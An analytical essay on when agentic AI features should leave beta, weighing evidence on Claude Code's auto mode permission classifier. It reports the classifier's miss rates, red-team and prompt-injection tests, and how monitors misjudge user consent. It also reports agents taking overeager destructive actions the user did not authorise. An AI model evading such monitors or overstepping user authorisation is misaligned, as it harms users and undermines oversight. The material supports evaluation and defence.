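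Testers gain experience during a beta, which complicates the promotion decision. In the invented eight-week beta, each tester passed 50 sessions in the third week, and less than a third of the record comes from the early stage where every public user will start. The developer should report incident rates separately for early and later sessions, and give the early rates more weight when predicting the first weeks after release.

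A change in the user base can also look like a change in the agent. Claude Code's longest turns (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. Anthropic suspects they shortened partly because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and partly because people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

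### When testers reported the fault and Microsoft missed it

Microsoft released an update to Windows 10 on October 2, 2018, and paused it two days later because some users had lost files. Microsoft's *Updated version of Windows 10 October 2018 Update released to Windows Insiders* (2018) explains the cause. Some users had redirected a standard folder, such as Documents, to another drive but left files in the old location. After the previous update, people with this setup had complained about empty duplicate folders. Microsoft wrote code to remove the duplicates, but that code, combined with another change, deleted the old folders and any files still in them.

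Members of Microsoft's volunteer testing programme, Windows Insider, had reported missing files months before the release. There are two accounts of why the reports didn't stop it, and both could be true. Fortune (2018), citing Engadget, attributed this to the small number of people affected. Windows Central's *How a major bug in the Windows 10 October 2018 Update slipped past Microsoft* cites unnamed sources who said engineers read the reports but confused them with an older, harmless problem. Some updates had logged people into a temporary account, where their folders looked empty although the files were safe.

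Microsoft put the data loss at 0.01% of installations. Liles and Mauceri (2019), of the Windows data science team, mention hundreds of thousands of Insiders in *Data, insights and listening to improve the customer experience*. If there were 300,000 Insiders and they lost files at the same rate, about 30 would have been affected, and their reports would have been mixed in with complaints about everything else. At that rate, about 70,000 of the more than 700 million devices then running Windows 10 would have lost files.

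The volunteers in this case included people with the vulnerable setup, and they reported the damage, so unrepresentative testers were not the main problem. Microsoft had no way to make a rare but severe report stand out, and it responded by letting testers rate the severity of each fault. The developer of an email agent could easily make the same mistake. If a tester writes that messages have vanished, support staff may assume the agent archived them, because that is what happened the last twenty times. One report of permanent loss should be enough for the developer to read the full record of that session.

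The choice of who gets a release first can also distort the evidence. Microsoft's *Windows 10 Quality approach for a complex ecosystem* (2018) describes offering updates first to a small share of "seekers", who actively look for them, and using a machine learning model to pick devices on which the update is likely to work well. This protects users, but a low failure rate among devices picked because they seemed unlikely to fail is weak evidence about other devices.

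Liles and Mauceri describe a way around this problem, which is to compare each version with the last one the same audience received. If Insiders have twice as much trouble as the public with every version, the comparison can still show that the new one is worse. But it won't predict the public's incident rate, and it can't be used when an agent first gains permission to send email.

### Early Firefox users distorted the data in both directions

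Mozilla's *Pocket Guide* describes the beta version of the Firefox browser as being for developers and early adopters. Beta users differ from other users in ways that matter for testing. Mozilla's *Size WebRender experiment for release 66* reports that about 2.5% of beta users had suitable hardware for a planned experiment on WebRender, Firefox's new graphics engine, compared with 5% of users of the finished browser.

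The first people to install each finished version of Firefox were also unusual, and they made it look worse on one measure and better on another. *Highlights in building data products at Mozilla* (2020), a data scientist's account of working there, reports that crash rates tended to spike just after a release because of the kinds of people who updated first, which set off many false alarms. Harter's *Controlled Experiments* reports that these early users also made Firefox's retention figures, which measure how many people keep using the browser, look better. Very active users updated first, and they were likely to stay anyway. Harter also found that people who encountered errors in Firefox were more likely to keep using it than people who encountered none, because heavy users encounter more errors.

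An agent's developer could make the same mistake. Testers who use the agent all day have more chances to suffer an incident, so those who suffered one may go on to use it more than other testers do, even if the incidents were harmful.

Mozilla's data scientists built a model to deal with the crash spikes. It used data from earlier releases and raised an alarm only when there was enough evidence of a real change. It also separated the share of users who had any crash from the average number of crashes per affected user. The same separation would be useful for the email agent, because eight misdirected emails from one unusual account need a different fix than eight from eight different people.

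### Reweighting the record

If a developer knows how its testers differ from the public, it can try to correct for the difference by reweighting. It calculates the incident rate for each group of testers, then averages those rates, weighting each by the group's share of the public.

Suppose experts have 1 incident per 100,000 sessions with the email agent and novices have 10. Experts account for 90% of beta sessions, but novices will account for 90% of sessions after release.

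| Group | Incidents per 100,000 sessions | Share of beta | Share of public | Weight per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 1 | 90% | 10% | 0.11 |
| Novices | 10 | 10% | 90% | 9 |
| Overall rate | | 1.9 | 9.1 | |

The beta rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9, and the public rate will be 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.1. The incident rate rises almost fivefold even though the agent is the same. Reweighting predicts this increase by giving each novice session a weight of 9 and each expert session a weight of 1/9.

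Reweighting makes the estimate much less precise. In a beta of 160,000 sessions, only 16,000 come from novices, and at their true rate the developer should expect 1.6 incidents among them. There is about a 20% chance of seeing none. The reweighted estimate would then be at most a small fraction of the true public rate, while the rule of three would give an upper limit of 19 per 100,000 for the novice rate. The whole beta predicts the public rate about as precisely as 18,000 sessions from randomly chosen members of the public would.

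Reweighting can't correct for people who are missing from the beta, because a group with no sessions has no incident rate to weight. Suppose no tester works in a small business where several people share one mailbox, but such businesses will account for 10% of public sessions. If the agent often confuses who wrote what, and these businesses have 100 incidents per 100,000 sessions, the public rate will be 18.2 instead of 9.1, and the beta data won't show the difference.

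*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) estimates how likely the next user is to meet a defect that the beta missed. The method divides the number of defects that appear in exactly one beta report by the total number of reports. If testers file 400 reports and 12 of them each describe a defect that nobody else mentions, the estimate is 3%. The estimate errs on the high side, which suits a release decision. But the method treats each report as a draw from the whole user population, so in a beta of volunteers the 3% applies to the next volunteer, not necessarily to the next user after release.

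The developer may also not have recorded the traits that matter. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (Young and Dillon, 2026) tests this using a Windows feature that Microsoft switched on for randomly chosen devices in December 2022, while other users could turn it on themselves. The random group showed the feature's true effect, and the volunteers showed what a company would have concluded without random assignment. Devices whose owners opted in had been used more beforehand.

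Young and Dillon used several statistical methods, including reweighting, to adjust for differences between volunteers and everyone else. For a general measure of performance, the adjusted estimates matched the experiment. For the outcome the feature was meant to change, even their best methods estimated a 54% reduction when the true figure was 43%. The traits they recorded explained almost none of the variation in that outcome. Without the experiment, the company would have had no direct way to know which of the two estimates to trust.

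To make the comparison fair, they also had to leave out a third of the devices that hadn't opted in, because similar devices almost never opted in. Their estimates therefore don't apply to those devices. When a company turns a feature on by default, it reaches the kind of people who would almost never have chosen it.

The problem also appeared at eBay. *Causal Inference in Repeated Observational Studies* (2015) examined a year of eBay product releases with 10.5 million users, who chose when to upgrade, and found that simple estimates were "hugely misleading".

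### Quotas, random assignment and default-on trials

The most direct remedy is to recruit the missing people. A developer can set quotas for groups such as novices, older users and shared mailboxes, and keep recruiting until it fills them. Stavova and colleagues advise companies to choose testers more carefully when they have fewer of them, and to match testers of international products to the culture of the users. Quotas can fill gaps that reweighting can't, but they cover only the traits someone thought to list. Recruits also still know that they are testing something, so they may read warnings more carefully than they otherwise would.

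Developers can also simulate some of the users missing from a volunteer beta before exposing anyone to the feature. Maiorano (2026) argues in *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* that developers rarely probe a system the way a confused user would, and describes model-driven test users who vary in knowledge, style and patience. One run of the test suite cost $0.17. In the case study, the agent often answered a research question correctly and then failed to carry out the action the user asked for next, which a test of single answers would have missed. Simulated users are a good way to find common misunderstandings cheaply, though they still reflect someone's assumptions about how novices behave.

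With random assignment, users don't choose whether they get the feature. The developer picks ordinary users at random, gives half of them the agent and compares the two halves. Harter explains that releasing a feature slowly is not a substitute at Mozilla because people have to open Firefox before it can update, so the updated group fills with active users while the other group fills with people who hardly use the browser.

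Someone usually has to give an agent a task, so even when a developer offers it to random users, those who use it have selected themselves. If 10,000 random users are offered the email agent and 2,000 try it, the developer can still fairly compare all 10,000 with a random group that wasn't offered it. But the result averages in 8,000 people who never used the agent. An agent that starts work by itself, such as one that sorts incoming mail, avoids this problem.

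A small default-on trial comes closest to the final release. The developer switches the feature on for perhaps 1% of ordinary accounts, tells those users clearly and lets them turn it off. If 5 million people are eligible, the trial reaches 50,000. At 20 sessions each a week, they would run a million sessions a week, so in three weeks they would complete the 3 million sessions that would take 1,000 volunteers almost three years. However, at the invented public rate of 9.1 incidents per 100,000 sessions, the trial would also cause about 91 incidents a week among people who never asked for the agent.

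These remedies work best in sequence. Quotas should come first, because they expose few people and can reveal a group with a very high incident rate. Random offers can then measure what testing with volunteers and recruits could not. A default-on trial makes sense only before a default-on release, and only once the developer has good evidence that the remaining incidents will be minor.

### Learning from people who did not agree to be tested

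The case for learning from real users is strong. Anthropic argues that an agent's independence in practice depends on the model, the product and the user, so tests before deployment can't fully capture it. Testing the model alone would not have shown that experienced users approve fewer actions and interrupt more. Microsoft makes a similar point about Windows, which in 2018 ran on 16 million combinations of hardware and drivers. Some faults appear only in unusual arrangements of files and accounts that no tester would think to build. If a developer doesn't learn from real use before full release, it will do so afterward, with far more people exposed.

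The objection is that beta testers can consent only for themselves. A tester accepts the risk that the email agent will damage their own mailbox, but a client whose contract goes to a competitor never accepted any risk and may not know that an agent was involved. The Windows update destroyed files belonging to the people who installed it, whereas an agent that sends messages can harm anyone in the tester's address book. Outsiders also have a harder time reporting the harm, because the feedback button is in the tester's copy of the product.

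One reply is that people already bear the consequences of other people's mistakes, such as emails sent to the wrong address. That is a fair defence if the agent makes no more mistakes than its user would, but developers often run a beta because they don't yet know whether that is true.

A better answer is to limit what the agent can do to outsiders during the beta. It could save drafts, or send only to colleagues whose organisation has joined the test. A delay of a few minutes before each message is sent would give the user time to cancel it. These limits matter even more in a default-on trial, which gives the most representative evidence but involves users who haven't volunteered either. If the agent does send mail to outsiders, a line at the bottom of each message could identify the agent and give an address for reporting mistakes. Some recipients would then report incidents that the sender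 never noticed.

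## Should the feature be compared with perfection or with what it replaces?

An email agent that misdirects one message in 500 is far from perfect, but its user may misdirect just as many. A similar comparison applies when a developer replaces user approval of each action with software checks. The developer can try to show that the software misses almost nothing, or only that it misses less than users did. Showing that it misses less than users did is much easier if they had stopped reading the approval prompts.

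Anthropic compared Claude Code's auto mode, an automated check, with what it replaced. Auto mode entered research preview in March 2026 and became the default on August 14. On October 22, Anthropic announced that most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans would get the same default the following week. By December, new versions of Claude Code started interactive terminal sessions in auto mode on every plan, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

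### How auto mode decides

With manual approval, Claude Code stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. Auto mode lets the agent read and search without a check. It also lets the agent edit files inside the project folder, because users can normally review and undo those edits with version control, which keeps earlier versions of the code. Nearly everything else goes to a classifier, a separate model that allows or blocks the action.

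The classifier mainly has to determine whether the user authorised the action. In March it received only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic left out the agent's explanations because they could persuade the classifier to allow a bad action, and left out tool results because they might contain planted instructions. The drawback is that the classifier has less information than the user. In the "cancel my job" case from Anthropic's log, for example, it couldn't determine whose job the agent had picked.

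A quick filter checks each action first and leans towards blocking it. The model then rechecks whatever the filter flagged, this time reasoning before it decides. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually finds a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

### The March results

Anthropic published three results with the research preview:

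| Actions tested | Number | Error measured | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | Safe action blocked | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Dangerous action allowed | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Dangerous action allowed | 5.7% |

False alarms block about 40 in 10,000 calls. Each is only a small inconvenience to the user, since Claude can usually try something else.

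The 17% represents about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 8% to 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to detect. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the quick filter and to decide what information the classifier should receive, so this was not a held-out test.

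Anthropic could have used the quick filter alone, which missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions but blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls. Adding the second step more than doubled the misses but cut false alarms to about one-twentieth.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change has not asked it to overwrite the project's shared history. Better detection of dangerous commands wouldn't fix this error.

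Anthropic wrote that whether 17% was acceptable "depends on what you're comparing against". Auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all permission checks, but arguably a step backwards for people who approved each action carefully. The March tests couldn't show which group was more typical, because none of them measured how many dangerous actions people catch. The 52 real cases can't supply that figure either, since Anthropic included some of them because employees had refused the actions.

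### How closely people read the prompts

Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts in Anthropic's March figures and 97% in its August figures. Anthropic attributes this largely to approval fatigue, where people who see many prompts stop paying attention to them. But the approval rate alone can't establish that, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the proposed actions were harmless.

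Anthropic adds that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Users are clearly willing to object, but people reject plans for many reasons unrelated to safety. Users' settings are better evidence. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether.

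Surveys of developers suggest that knowing the risks doesn't make people read more carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code often approved at least one type of action without close review. The survey included 65 developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of the seven types of action, they reported approving without close review more often than other developers did.

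The approval prompts are partly to blame. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effect on the files clear. A short command can run a long script, so a user who sees only the command has little basis for refusing it.

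A 97% approval rate is weak evidence that users would choose auto mode as their default. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns against taking approvals as a sign that users would like the prompts to go away. People may click "allow" out of habit or fatigue, or because they need to keep working, without wanting the system to make the same decision for them in future.

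### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's August announcement included a direct measurement of how often people catch a dangerous command. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

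Anthropic gave the classifier the same commands. It published the totals and the number of disagreements, and the other cells follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

The testers caught 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed, so adding their review to the classifier's would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. They also became less attentive over a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

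The task was artificial. A tester has less reason to read a command than a developer whose own database the command could delete. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. The study could have made people look much less attentive than they are, but real users would still have to be more than six times as good as the testers to match the classifier.

The 89% is weaker evidence than the 13.6%. The vendor planted the dangerous commands, whereas a real overeager action arises from the user's request and can look like part of the job. A classifier that compares each action with that request may catch planted commands more easily. Anthropic also doesn't say how many different commands the study used. If the vendor used 20, the study effectively tested the classifier on 20 situations rather than 1,053. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%,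 so the result also needs a false alarm rate. The announcement doesn't include one, and the 0.4% from March describes an earlier version.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two modes in real work, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant a score of at least 7 out of 10, the level of deleting rows from a production database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those under auto mode.

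This evidence comes from people doing their own work with their own files at risk, so it avoids the main objection to the tester study. But it has two other problems, either of which could reverse the result.

The percentages apply only to flagged sessions. Anthropic did not publish how often each mode led to a flag. With invented totals, auto mode could have the lower percentage and still cause more harm:

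| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions (invented) | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions (invented) | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Share of flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 | 72 |

The ranking changes if auto mode sessions are flagged more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. That might happen if auto mode sessions run longer and contain more for the safety systems to flag. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the numbers of flagged and total sessions in each mode.

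Nobody assigned users to a mode at random, either, and Anthropic recommends manual approval for sensitive work. If users followed that advice, the manual sessions would include more work on production systems, where severe harm is possible. A careless reviewer could then allow more harm than a weak classifier because the reviewer's tasks were more dangerous. The difference between 6.3% and 2.4% may reflect a real advantage of auto mode, but the comparison can't separate that advantage from the effect of different tasks.

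### The two outside tests

Anthropic says that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. Two of the main tests, by Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs, measured how well auto mode resists attacks and included no human reviewers for comparison.

Apollo, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions over two weeks. It passed successful attacks to Anthropic, which improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more context about the code repository and where data was going. Apollo then ran a held-out set of attacks. The improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

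Across the shared and held-out attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement on the held-out set is good evidence that Anthropic did more than patch the attacks it had seen. But the 7% includes attacks that Anthropic had worked on, so the rate for unfamiliar ones may be higher. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the methods and lessons but doesn't give miss rates. One lesson, which matches the March misses, is that a monitor needs a better account of what it means for a user to authorise an action, especially in tasks that last for hours or days.

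Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and Anthropic had not seen them. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with auto mode on. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound depends on what counts as an independent observation:

- If all 720 attempts are independent, the bound is 3/720, or about 0.4%.
- If repeated attempts in a scenario tell us nothing new, the bound is 3/72, or about 4%.

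The higher figure is safer to use, but neither figure covers attacks unlike those in the test. Later in August, Willison (2026) reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time.

The Trajectory result also provides little evidence about the classifier, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average with permission checks bypassed. If each of the three models faced 720 attempts, about two of the 2,160 succeeded, which left auto mode almost nothing to prevent. Trajectory had optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to the newer ones.

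OpenAI's results in the same test are more useful for judging whether an automated check can help, because GPT-5.6 Sol was vulnerable enough for the check to matter. Attacks on it succeeded 19.03% of the time (137 successes) with full access and 5.83% of the time (42 successes) with Codex's own automatic review.

Anthropic hired the testers, commissioned the Trajectory evaluation, analyzed its own sessions and chose which results to publish. A developer in this position can leave out its least favorable measurements, such as the false alarm rate after the classifier became stricter. That doesn't make the published figures wrong, and the held-out attacks limited Anthropic's ability to tune for a good score.

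### An independent test with an 81% miss rate

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the spring version of auto mode on deliberately vague requests. The 128 prompts covered four kinds of maintenance work: deleting old branches (separate lines of work on the code), cancelling jobs, restarting services and clearing out stored files. They varied in how specific the request was, how many items it might cover and how much was at stake. A fixed rule determined which items the user had authorised the agent to touch. For example, "my stale job for ticket 4812" covered a job with that ticket number only if it belonged to the user and was in the right queue.

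The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 were unsafe, and auto mode allowed 115 of them:

| Type of action | Unsafe actions | Allowed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked by the classifier | 91 | 64 | 70.3% |
| File edits inside the project, which auto mode does not check | 51 | 51 | 100% |
| All actions | 142 | 115 | 81.0% |

The 17% and 81% figures describe nearly the same product, but Ji and colleagues say they aren't directly comparable. File edits explain part of the difference. Anthropic exempts these edits because users can normally undo them, but some files in this test represented live resources, where that reasoning doesn't hold. Without the file edits, the miss rate is still 70.3%.

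Most of the remaining difference probably comes from how the two sets of actions came about. Anthropic's 52 cases had been conspicuous enough for somebody to refuse or flag them. Ji and colleagues placed authorised and unauthorised items side by side, often with very similar names, to make the agent likely to pick a wrong one. The classifier had trouble with this kind of judgment in March, when it detected the danger but misjudged the user's consent. The results also depend heavily on one task, clearing out stored files, which accounted for 78 of the 115 misses. Without it, the overall miss rate would be 64%.

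On vague requests, the classifier had trouble telling safe actions from unsafe ones. Besides letting unsafe actions through, it blocked 22 of the 69 safe actions it checked (31.9%), compared with 0.4% of ordinary calls in Anthropic's test. When the prompts involved higher stakes, it caught more unsafe actions but also blocked far more safe ones.

Ji and colleagues also ran the same prompts with all permission checks off. The agent finished the task safely in 32.8% of cases with auto mode and 29.7% without checks, a gain of four tasks in 128. This weakens Anthropic's claim that auto mode is a substantial improvement on having no checks, at least for vague requests.

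The 81% is not a fair estimate for ordinary coding or for the current version. Anthropic has since given the classifier more context and many more rules, including one against changes to a shared computing cluster that reach beyond what the user named. But vague requests are common, and the gap between 17% and 70% shows that a classifier has no single miss rate. The whole run cost $16.09 in computing, so Anthropic could easily repeat it with each new version and publish the results next to those from real traffic.

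### What the user would otherwise have done

Ji and colleagues didn't test people on the same prompts, so their result can't show whether auto mode is worse than manual approval. To find out, a developer has to decide which kind of manual approval to compare it with, or whether something else is the right comparison.

| Alternative | What the evidence shows about it | How auto mode compares |
|---|---|---|
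| All checks off | A quarter of interactive sessions started this way | Safer, though only slightly on vague requests |
| Habitual clicking | Testers caught 13.6% of planted commands | Much safer for each dangerous action |
| Careful review | Nobody measured how much it catches | Probably worse on high-stakes work |
| A sandbox | Limits the possible damage and removes most prompts | Unclear, but the two can work together |
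| No agent | No comparison of harm | Adds new risks and removes some human errors |

Auto mode looks strongest when compared with habitual clicking, because it misses 11% of dangerous actions instead of 86%. But those rates are per action, and removing prompts lets the agent do more. Anthropic reports that users at Team and Enterprise customers that adopted auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, and that tasks run longer without interruption. By the tester study's figures, dangerous attempts would have to rise nearly eightfold before auto mode let through more of them than habitual clicking does, or fivefold using the 17% miss rate from March. More work at the same level of risk would increase dangerous attempts by far less than that.

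Careful review is harder to assess because how much a person must catch to beat the classifier depends on the action. A careful user would need to catch more than 89% of the planted commands or more than 83% of the overeager actions from March. On the vague requests, catching a third would have been enough to beat the spring version. People also have an advantage on those requests because they usually know which job or folder is theirs. Anthropic seems to accept this, since it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and its documentation warns against treating auto mode as a replacement for review on sensitive operations.

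That advice is sensible, but a default also applies to sensitive work unless the user changes it. Anthropic let users who had set another mode keep it or asked them once whether to switch. But someone new to Claude Code starts in auto mode and may not know which operations are sensitive, or that another mode exists.

### Sandboxes and doing without the agent

A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files and networks a program can reach. It prevents some kinds of damage even if nobody recognises that a command is dangerous. Ji and colleagues cite an earlier Anthropic figure that sandboxing reduced permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%.

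A session with 100 prompts would have about 16 in a sandbox, and the testers were most attentive early in a session. If fewer prompts keep people more alert, a sandbox with manual approval of the remaining actions could do considerably better than the 13.6% that Anthropic used as its baseline. The August evidence includes no test of this combination, even though Claude Code already offered it.

Anthropic objects that sandboxes take work to maintain. Users have to configure each new capability, and tasks that need the network or the rest of the computer break the isolation. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) adds that approving everything inside a sandbox is safe only if someone has configured the sandbox correctly. A sandbox helps even less with an agent that sends email, because the harm comes through access that the user meant to give it. The sandbox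 can keep the agent away from the user's tax files, but it can't block unwanted messages without also blocking wanted ones.

Developers can use auto mode and a sandbox together, as Anthropic's documentation explains. In March, Anthropic recommended isolated environments for everyone using auto mode. Its later documentation listed isolation as optional, with a sandbox or container as an extra layer of defence. The published tests support some relaxation of the earlier advice, but they compared auto mode with a person responding to prompts, not with auto mode inside a sandbox, as Anthropic had previously advised.

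Comparing auto mode with not using an agent was less relevant to the August decision, because most of the people affected already used Claude Code, but it matters more for new users. Someone who used to restart services by hand no longer risks restarting the wrong one personally, but now risks the agent doing it. None of Anthropic's tests compared those two risks. Measuring them would require giving the same tasks to people with and without the agent, then counting the harm per finished task.

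### A weak baseline is easy to beat

Habitual clicking is a low standard for comparison. A classifier that caught 30% of the planted commands would have done twice as well as the testers but still missed 70%. If a feature only had to beat the old check to be promoted, developers with the worst approval prompts would find it easiest to remove them.

Developers also design those prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* notes that most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line, which gives the user very little information. A developer could explain what a command would change and whether the user could undo it, and ask only about actions where a mistake would be serious. The developer should test people with the best prompts it could reasonably offer before concluding that they are bad at approving actions.

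Demanding perfection would also be a mistake. If Anthropic had waited for a classifier with no misses, many users would have gone on clicking through prompts or bypassing them, which would probably have caused more harm. Willison (2026) took a reasonable middle position the day after the August announcement. He accepted that auto mode was better than constant requests for approval, but noted that it still missed 11% of the planted commands and asked for more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results. He preferred to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

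To leave beta, the feature should do better than what its users would actually have done on the same tasks, and its remaining severe failures should be rare enough to accept whatever the comparison shows. Auto mode probably meets the first condition for ordinary coding by people who approve actions out of habit. The tester study supports that conclusion even after a large allowance for its artificial setting. The published evidence doesn't settle whether auto mode meets the second condition, because Anthropic gives no rate of severe harm across all sessions.

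The case is weaker for the apps that received the new default in October. Anthropic says in its announcement that its data is specifically for Claude Code. Claude in Chrome already had a similar classifier, but its published tests didn't measure how well people review actions either. Office workers may see a handful of prompts a day rather than dozens, and they may read them. Their agents also send email, which nobody can undo the way a programmer undoes an edit. Both differences make manual approval look better than it did in Claude Code, so Anthropic would need a new baseline from those users before claiming auto mode is an improvement.

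## Which software release practices carry over to agents?

Engineers who run large online services have long released changes knowing that tests won't find every fault. Four of their practices are worth copying for agents: written graduation criteria, staged rollout with a comparison group, error budgets, and launch review with a tested off switch. But these practices were developed for failures such as crashes and slow pages, which usually stop once engineers restore the old version.

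### Written graduation criteria

Kubernetes is open-source software for running programs across many machines. Its developers put new features behind a feature gate, a setting that turns the feature on or off, and move them through alpha, beta and general availability. Kubernetes' *Moving Forward From Beta* (2020) explains that alpha features are usually off by default, while beta features are on and operators can opt out. A Kubernetes beta therefore reaches people who didn't opt in, unlike most betas of agentic features.

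Kubernetes tightened its release rules with *KEP-5241* (2025). Before a feature is turned on by default, its developers must now meet every functional, security, monitoring and testing requirement and fix every known problem. To move the feature to general availability, they then only have to resolve the problems beta users found, and they can't make significant changes as part of that move. The reasoning is that operators can't be expected to track the stage of every feature, and that what matters to them is whether it runs by default in production.

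For agents, too, the strictest evidence should come before the step that reaches people who did not opt in, whatever the release is called. Under the Kubernetes rule, Anthropic could not have added automatic approval to Claude in Chrome on the day the extension became generally available. A capability added later gets its own gate and goes through the stages separately, so the Microsoft 365 connector's ability to send email would have reached users as a new alpha feature rather than as an update to a mature one.

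Someone other than the feature's developers should also have a say in the criteria. According to Kubernetes' *KEP-1194* (2019), a feature's authors and approvers used to set its criteria themselves. They were normally its developers, and they sometimes overlooked the needs of people running the software. The project created a separate production readiness team and planned an automated check to block any promotion the team had not reviewed. These reviews can slow releases. Kubernetes accepts delays that come from improving the feature but regards delays caused by a shortage of reviewers as harmful.

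### Staged rollout with a comparison group

In a staged rollout, a small part of the service (the canary) gets the new version while the rest (the control) keeps the old one. In an example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, a faulty version fails 20% of the requests it receives but handles 5% of traffic, so only 1% of all requests fail. That rise is easy to miss in the overall error rate, so engineers have to count errors separately for each version. If the canary does much worse than the control, they pause the rollout and restore the old version.

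Suppose an agent causes 2 serious incidents per 100,000 sessions, and its users run 100 million sessions a week:

| Share of sessions | Sessions a week | Serious incidents a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 million | 20 |
| 10% | 10 million | 200 |
| 100% | 100 million | 2,000 |

Stopping after a week at 1% limits the damage to about 20 incidents, compared with 2,000 in a week at full release. If nobody notices the problem until after another week at 10%, the total is about 220.

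The comparison group helps the developer notice when a new version causes more incidents. If the old version causes 1 incident per 100,000 sessions, a million sessions should produce about 10. Chance alone would produce 20 or more only about one time in 300, so 20 is a strong warning. But if the developer detects only a quarter of incidents, it will see about 5 where it expected 2 or 3, and chance alone would produce 5 or more about one time in nine. A staged rollout with poor detection can therefore expose a million sessions to a faulty agent and still end in approval.

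Google warns against comparing the whole service before and after a change, because time is one of the largest causes of variation. This matters even more for agents, whose users, tasks and websites all change from month to month. The old and new versions should run at the same time, with users assigned to them at random for the reasons discussed earlier about volunteers.

Comparing two versions can't show that either is good enough. The tool described in *canary analysis* (2018) checks whether Google's canary is meaningfully worse than the control, not whether it is healthy in absolute terms. If the old agent leaks one file a day, a new agent that leaks at the same rate will pass. Google therefore recommends absolute targets as well.

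### Error budgets

An error budget turns an absolute target into a rule about releases. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) sets one out for a game service at Google. The target is for 99.9% of requests to succeed, so the budget is 0.1%. If the service gets a million requests in four weeks, up to 1,000 can fail. Once failures exceed the budget, the team halts all releases except urgent fixes and security patches until the service meets its target again. The chief technology officer settles disputes about the calculation.

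An error budget appeals to an agent's developer mainly because people argue about the consequences of exceeding it before anyone has a launch date to defend. Suppose the developer budgets for 0.5 serious incidents per 100,000 sessions, or 2,000 in four weeks of full use. The agent in the table would use up that budget in its first week of full release. At 1% of sessions, it would use only 1% of the budget each week, so the developer could keep studying it.

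But a budget of 2,000 serious incidents is uncomfortable. A player whose request fails can usually try again, and one failed request is much like another. If an agent sent a client list to a competitor, that would count as one incident, the same as if it muddled a week of meetings. Thurgood requires a formal review when a single event uses more than 20% of the budget, but here that event would have to cause more than 400 incidents. An agent needs a separate budget for each severity band, and one confirmed case of irreversible harm should trigger the review.

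Exemptions need care too. Under Thurgood's policy, a team may carry on with other work if hired penetration testers used up the budget. An agent's developer could reasonably exempt failures caused by its own red team, but not those caused by real attackers, because those failures harm users.

### Launch review and the off switch

Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* describes a team of launch engineers who audited new products and signed off on those they judged safe. They belonged to the part of the company responsible for reliability, which gave them a reason to resist a rushed launch. Each question on their checklist had to be justified, ideally by an earlier disaster to which its absence had contributed. At one point, adding a question required a vice president's approval. Google limited additions because it had found that engineers sidestep a review they consider too burdensome.

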